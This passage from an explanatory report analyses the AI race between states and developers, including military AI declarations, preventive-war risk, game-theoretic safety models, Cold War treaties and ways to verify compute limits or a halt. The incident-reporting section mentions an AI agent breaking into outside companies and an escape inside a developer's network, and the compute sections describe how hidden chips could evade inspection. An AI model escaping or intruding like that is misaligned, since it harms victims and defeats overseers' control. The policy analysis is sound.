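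| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text mostly called for responsible use and further discussion. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the countries that endorsed it.

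The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but not ones that restricted them more than their adversaries. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance. Support fell even though the text was voluntary, which suggests that countries were worried about more than being legally bound.

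### Power shifts and nuclear decisions

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States raced to superintelligence, it would risk being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the technology. Only one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The danger of war comes partly from the speed of military AI. If leaders have only minutes to respond to an attack, they may be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

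Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt all would. A weaker state that feared losing its missiles to a surprise attack might want them to launch automatically. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI might decide more rationally than frightened people. But it might also overlook something a person would grasp intuitively, or an enemy might manipulate it.

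AI could also make war more likely by making it harder to know which state is stronger. AI capability is hard to measure, so two states may each expect to win and choose to fight. An undetected cyberattack could make this worse, because a state might enter a crisis unaware that its enemy had already disabled some of its defences.

A state may even attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10 percent chance once its rival had superintelligence. The rival may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so the first state might prefer to fight now.

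Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence, and so remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

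They also give reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take AI more seriously if they saw a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories adds to the danger.

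A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to do that research together. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the risk of losing control of AI as a reason to race. He argued that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would slow down once it was ahead.

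The argument about preventive war is strongest as a warning about what leaders might believe. It depends much less on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage than on whether a government expected it to. The risk of preventive war should therefore be low as long as leaders do not take superintelligence seriously.

### Why armed forces want reliable weapons

Armed forces have strong reasons of their own to avoid unreliable AI. A weapon that malfunctions can miss the enemy, waste ammunition or kill the soldiers who use it. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Automated systems had misidentified the aircraft as missiles, and crews had very little time to check the identification.

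Reliability can also matter more than speed on the battlefield. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because the enemy camouflages them. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Maven has probably improved since then, but a commander who knew these figures would have had good reason to keep people involved.

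Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that many Chinese defence experts also doubted whether their military's AI was trustworthy enough for combat. Rivals can benefit from each other's safety measures. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way.

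An army suffers when its weapons miss or hit its own troops, which should limit how far it cuts testing. It suffers much less when they kill foreign civilians, so this incentive protects those civilians less. Peacetime tests may also never reveal how two automated forces would react to each other in a crisis. The missiles that struck Minab seem to have worked as designed, but the coordinates they were given were out of date, which a test of their accuracy would not have revealed.

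## How common rules would change the race

A common rule can make a race safer, have no effect or do harm, depending on what it restricts and whom it binds. It has a clear advantage over restraint by one competitor. In Gan's model of three companies, one company's caution reduced the danger only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three. But a rule can prevent work that was worth its risk, and if nobody can check compliance, it may give the advantage to whoever breaks it.

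### When developers need a rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers compete in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses all its earnings. The two share each round's revenue in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish also wins a large prize.

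In the paper's example, precautions cost 1 per round, the revenue is 4, the prize is 10,000 and *s* is 1.5. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. The table gives a developer's average earnings per round at three levels of risk, leaving out the chance that customers discover unsafe conduct.

| Risk of a setback | Safe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
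|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 a round from it. Adding half the revenue and subtracting the cost of precautions brings this to 51. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 75 a round from the prize, or 77 with half the revenue. At a 60 percent risk, each can expect 40 percent of that, or 30.8.

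At 60 percent, both developers would be better off if both took precautions, but each earns more by skipping them, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that made both take precautions would help them. At 20 percent, the same rule would lower each developer's payoff by about 10 a round, because speed is worth the risk.

Developers may not need a rule when the risk is 90 percent. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever earns more. If half of them are safe, a safe developer earns 25.8 on average, while an unsafe one earns 45.9 at a 60 percent risk but only 11.5 at 90 percent. Unsafe conduct therefore spreads at 60 percent, and safe conduct spreads at 90 percent.

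When the prize is much larger than the revenue, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safety spreads without a rule if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With an *s* of 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent, and developers need a rule only when *p* is between them. With more developers in each race, the upper limit rises until safety never spreads without a rule, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

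In a very long race, revenue matters more than the prize, and developers can be too cautious. Suppose customers discover unsafe conduct half the time and then buy only from the rival. At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe developers would earn about 1.2 a round, while two safe developers would earn 1. Safe conduct still spreads, because a safe developer gains all the customers who leave its unsafe rival. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise earnings in this case.

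These results count only what developers earn. At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe developers together earn about 21 a round more than two safe ones, so a rule would still be worthwhile if their setbacks harmed the public by more than that amount. Regulators also rarely know the risk, *p*, before a technology is in wide use. The volunteers in a similar game barely distinguished a 60 percent risk from a 90 percent one, so real developers may not become careful even when the risk is high enough that they would earn more by doing so.

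### Penalties, rewards and pledges

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces unsafe conduct in the range where developers need a rule, even if the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. But if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also deters developers from taking risks that would have been worth taking.

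Safe developers could instead speed each other up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Suppose *s* is 1.5, and helping slows a developer by 1.5 units of speed but speeds up its partner by 3. Under the paper's formula, helpers can then outcompete unsafe developers when the risk is above about 44 percent, instead of the usual 78. But developers that accept help and give none do better still, so helpers remain rare. Punishment usually works better than rewards where developers need a rule, but rewards don't discourage useful risks.

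The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. This makes sense if the harm would fall only on the developer. But if the technology could cause a catastrophe for everyone, too little caution could do far more harm than too much.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a third possibility, voluntary pledges. Two developers can agree to be safe, and only those who break the agreement face a penalty. In the main version, developers willing to pledge act unsafely if their rival refuses. At a 60 percent risk, two developers who keep a pledge earn 51 each, minus the small cost of making it, while one that refuses faces an unsafe rival and earns 30.8. At 20 percent, two that refuse earn 61.6 each, so they have no reason to pledge.

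*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares races with no penalties, penalties for all unsafe conduct, and penalties only for broken pledges. Pledges backed by penalties greatly reduce harmful conduct without suppressing useful risks. A regulator would not need to know the risk if developers could learn it from experience, but they cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that would end the race. The Seoul commitments also lack the penalty on which the result depends.

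Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe conduct when a few developers had many connections and most had few. They suggest that a regulator could influence the rest through a well-connected minority. This approach may help with the many companies that build on frontier models, but it should help less at the frontier, where a handful of developers all compete with one another.

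### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

A rule for only one of the companies behind a product can make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two such companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model and does some safety work on it. A specialist then adapts the model, for example for hospitals, and can do more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

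Suppose that the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The creator can stop its safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference, and the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The creator then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than before. The specialist earns only 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.04, but this is better than abandoning the product.

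Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated safety level backfires. In their own example, where the companies also bargain over the split, the drop is much smaller, from 0.50 to 0.49. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

Rules for both companies work better. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final safety level doubles and each company earns 0.25. A promise would not achieve this, because once the creator had done its share, the specialist would gain by doing less.

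The two companies are partners, so the result does not apply directly to rival states. It is more relevant to laws that regulate hospitals or employers that use AI but not the companies that make the underlying models. Between rivals, a one-sided rule can backfire for a different reason. In Gan's model of two countries, a domestic limit on risk raised the danger worldwide because it let a less careful follower catch up.

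### Three treaties

No higher authority inspects states or punishes them for cheating, so a treaty between rivals must make compliance worthwhile in other ways. Three Cold War treaties show that compliance depends heavily on what a treaty limits.

| Treaty | What it limited | How others could detect cheating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout, sound waves and satellites | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground |
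| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making and storing biological weapons | Spies, defectors and accidents | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Trade records and measurements of the air | Every UN member joined, and production fell by about 99 percent |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check them. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, and in early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Moscow offered three. They reached an agreement within months by dropping the part they could not verify. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after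 1963 than before. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The Biological Weapons Convention had a much broader ban and no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within a few years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat manager who defected later, said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too.

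The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders a reason to join. Members stopped buying the restricted chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later stopped selling to them. Developing countries received extra time and money to switch to substitutes. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The treaty had an easier task than an AI agreement would, because companies could make substitutes at a reasonable cost and no country expected a military advantage from the restricted chemicals.

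Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their own terms make joining and complying worthwhile. An AI treaty could do this through a trade measure, such as a rule that members sell advanced chips and cloud computing only to countries that accept inspections. The measure would put less pressure on China as Chinese chips improved, and none on the United States unless it joined first.

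### Incident reports and shared tests

Negotiators could choose among at least four kinds of AI rule, and the rules that would slow the race more are harder to verify.

| Rule | What others must check | What they can check in 2026 | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That a country reports every serious incident | Incidents that harm outsiders | Companies that fear lawsuits, and armed forces |
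| Shared test methods | That developers test their real models properly | Released models, above all open-weight ones | Developers with secret models, and governments that oppose mandatory tests |
| Limits on computing used for training | What known chips are doing, and whether hidden chips exist | Most large data centres, but not reliably what runs in them | The United States, China and their leading developers |
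| Conditional halt | Computing, research and whether the condition for a halt has arisen | Only some of these | The same, and anyone who expects to win the race |

Incident reporting would be the least demanding rule for competitors, because it would not require them to slow down. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States has an interest in such cooperation even if it does not trust China. But they also say a developer might stay silent because everyone can learn from a report, while the company that makes it bears the burden and may reveal a weakness to attackers.

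When a country reports no AI incidents, other countries cannot tell whether any occurred. If an AI agent breaks into outside companies, as OpenAI's did, the victims may discover it themselves, but an escape that ends inside the developer's own network has no outside victims to discover it. Governments could encourage honest reporting by reducing penalties for those who report promptly and punishing those who conceal incidents, much as only those who break their word are punished in the pledge model. Armed forces would probably demand an exemption, since a report could reveal what their systems can do.

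Shared test methods would let each government understand the other's results. American and British officials have already tested Chinese open-weight models without needing Beijing's permission. China cannot examine the best American models as closely, because their developers keep the weights private. Neither the United States nor China can test a model that the other has not released. Even in Britain, official testing before release depends on the developers' agreement (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

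A test also becomes less useful once developers know the questions, because they can train a model to pass it. Governments would therefore have to agree on the method while keeping some questions secret, especially those about weapons. Bessent's interest in comparing test methods suggests that Washington might accept such an agreement. A common rule would go further and forbid the release or use of models that failed. The Trump administration opposes such regulation, and China might suspect that American officials had designed the tests to exclude Chinese models.

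### Limits on computing

A limit on the computing used for training would restrain the race more directly. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors would have to check that known data centres stayed within the limit, follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and find any chips that a country had hidden.

At known sites, inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and data traffic, install cameras and repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. If none of these methods worked, they could confirm that the machines were off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how declared chips are working, but it does not address undeclared ones.

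Automatic checks are less advanced. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would be better. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and four more years to put them into widespread use. Existing laws rely on developers to report their own computing.

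New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. But a growing share of the chips in Chinese data centres comes from Chinese factories, and inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to track those.

Hidden chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million might still have no known owner.

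Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a government tried to hide a data centre, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. These estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

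How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a set number of operations, which varies by proposal from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 10,000 hidden chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month but would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. At the same speed, 100,000 chips could reach 10<sup>27</sup> in less than ten months.

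A high limit on computing power is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power, so governments would have to lower the limit over time to prevent the same dangers. Eventually a small hidden site could have enough computing power to exceed it.

Both leading countries have reasons to refuse common rules. The United States would give up part of its large advantage in computing power. China would have to admit inspectors, who might learn how good its chips are and where its data centres are. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need only show when someone has tampered with it, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do. Such equipment would make inspections cheaper but would not remove the fear of spying.

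### A conditional halt

Under a conditional halt, countries would agree to stop advancing AI if a specified danger appeared, such as a model that could improve itself without human help. They would resume once they had shown that it was safe to continue.

Inspectors verifying a halt would have to check more than computing, because better algorithms can advance AI without more chips. A lasting halt might therefore also have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including whistleblower protection, search warrants, reviews of training code and spying. Some are not ready to use, and some may prove undesirable. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a researcher working on a new idea with a small computer, which is more like Soviet biological weapons work in civilian laboratories than a nuclear explosion.

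Governments would also have to agree on when the halt should begin. A company that expected its next model to trigger a halt could postpone the test that would reveal the danger. Governments would therefore first need shared tests run by outside evaluators.

Inspectors would also have to work faster as the halt went on, because growing computing power shortens the time a cheat needs to catch up. In Gan's two-country example, inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the halt. If it began a year into the halt, they would be too late, because the follower would overtake the leader after 8.6 months.

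Monitoring that deters cheating may also be too weak to reassure the other side. In Gan's example, at the lowest level of monitoring that would deter a rational country, one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Under the same formula, cutting that rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. This would cost about three and a half times what either country gains from the halt, so neither would pay for it.

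A long halt is harder still. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree on terms in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, the agreement in Gan's example would lengthen from 19 months to only about 25. It would be shorter between closer rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These illustrative figures suggest that a five-year halt would need much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop computing power from growing.

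### Incumbents, leads and cheating

Rules can protect large companies from new competitors. In their work on pledges, Han and colleagues warn that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on big firms. A test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company that spends billions, but it could ruin a small one. A rule that applied only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power would spare most start-ups, because few can afford to train such models. If governments lowered the threshold, the rule would cover more start-ups. A start-up that reached the frontier could be as dangerous as an established company, so a rule that exempted companies based on size alone could miss some of the developers it was meant to cover.

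A rule could also lock in one country's lead, depending on how negotiators write it. If each country must stop at its present level, the leader stays ahead while the halt lasts, and China has already objected to safety proposals that preserve an American advantage. If both must stay below the same ceiling, the follower can catch up, and Washington would object. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar conflict by giving poorer countries more time and money. An AI agreement could offer the follower access to some of the leader's technology, though the leader would have to trust its rival not to use it for weapons.

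Cheating is a more serious problem, because an agreement could leave the side that complies worse off than an open race would. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, but this did less strategic damage than it might have, because the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain an advantage that no other weapon could offset.

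Governments can reduce this danger by limiting only what they can observe, as they did in 1963, and by staying able to resume work quickly if a rival cheats. The threat to resume deters cheating only if the honest country would carry it out despite the danger of a renewed race. In Gan's example, the honest country would resume, because losing control of AI to its rival is worse for it than the added risk. A government that feared catastrophe more than defeat might wait instead, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to comply.
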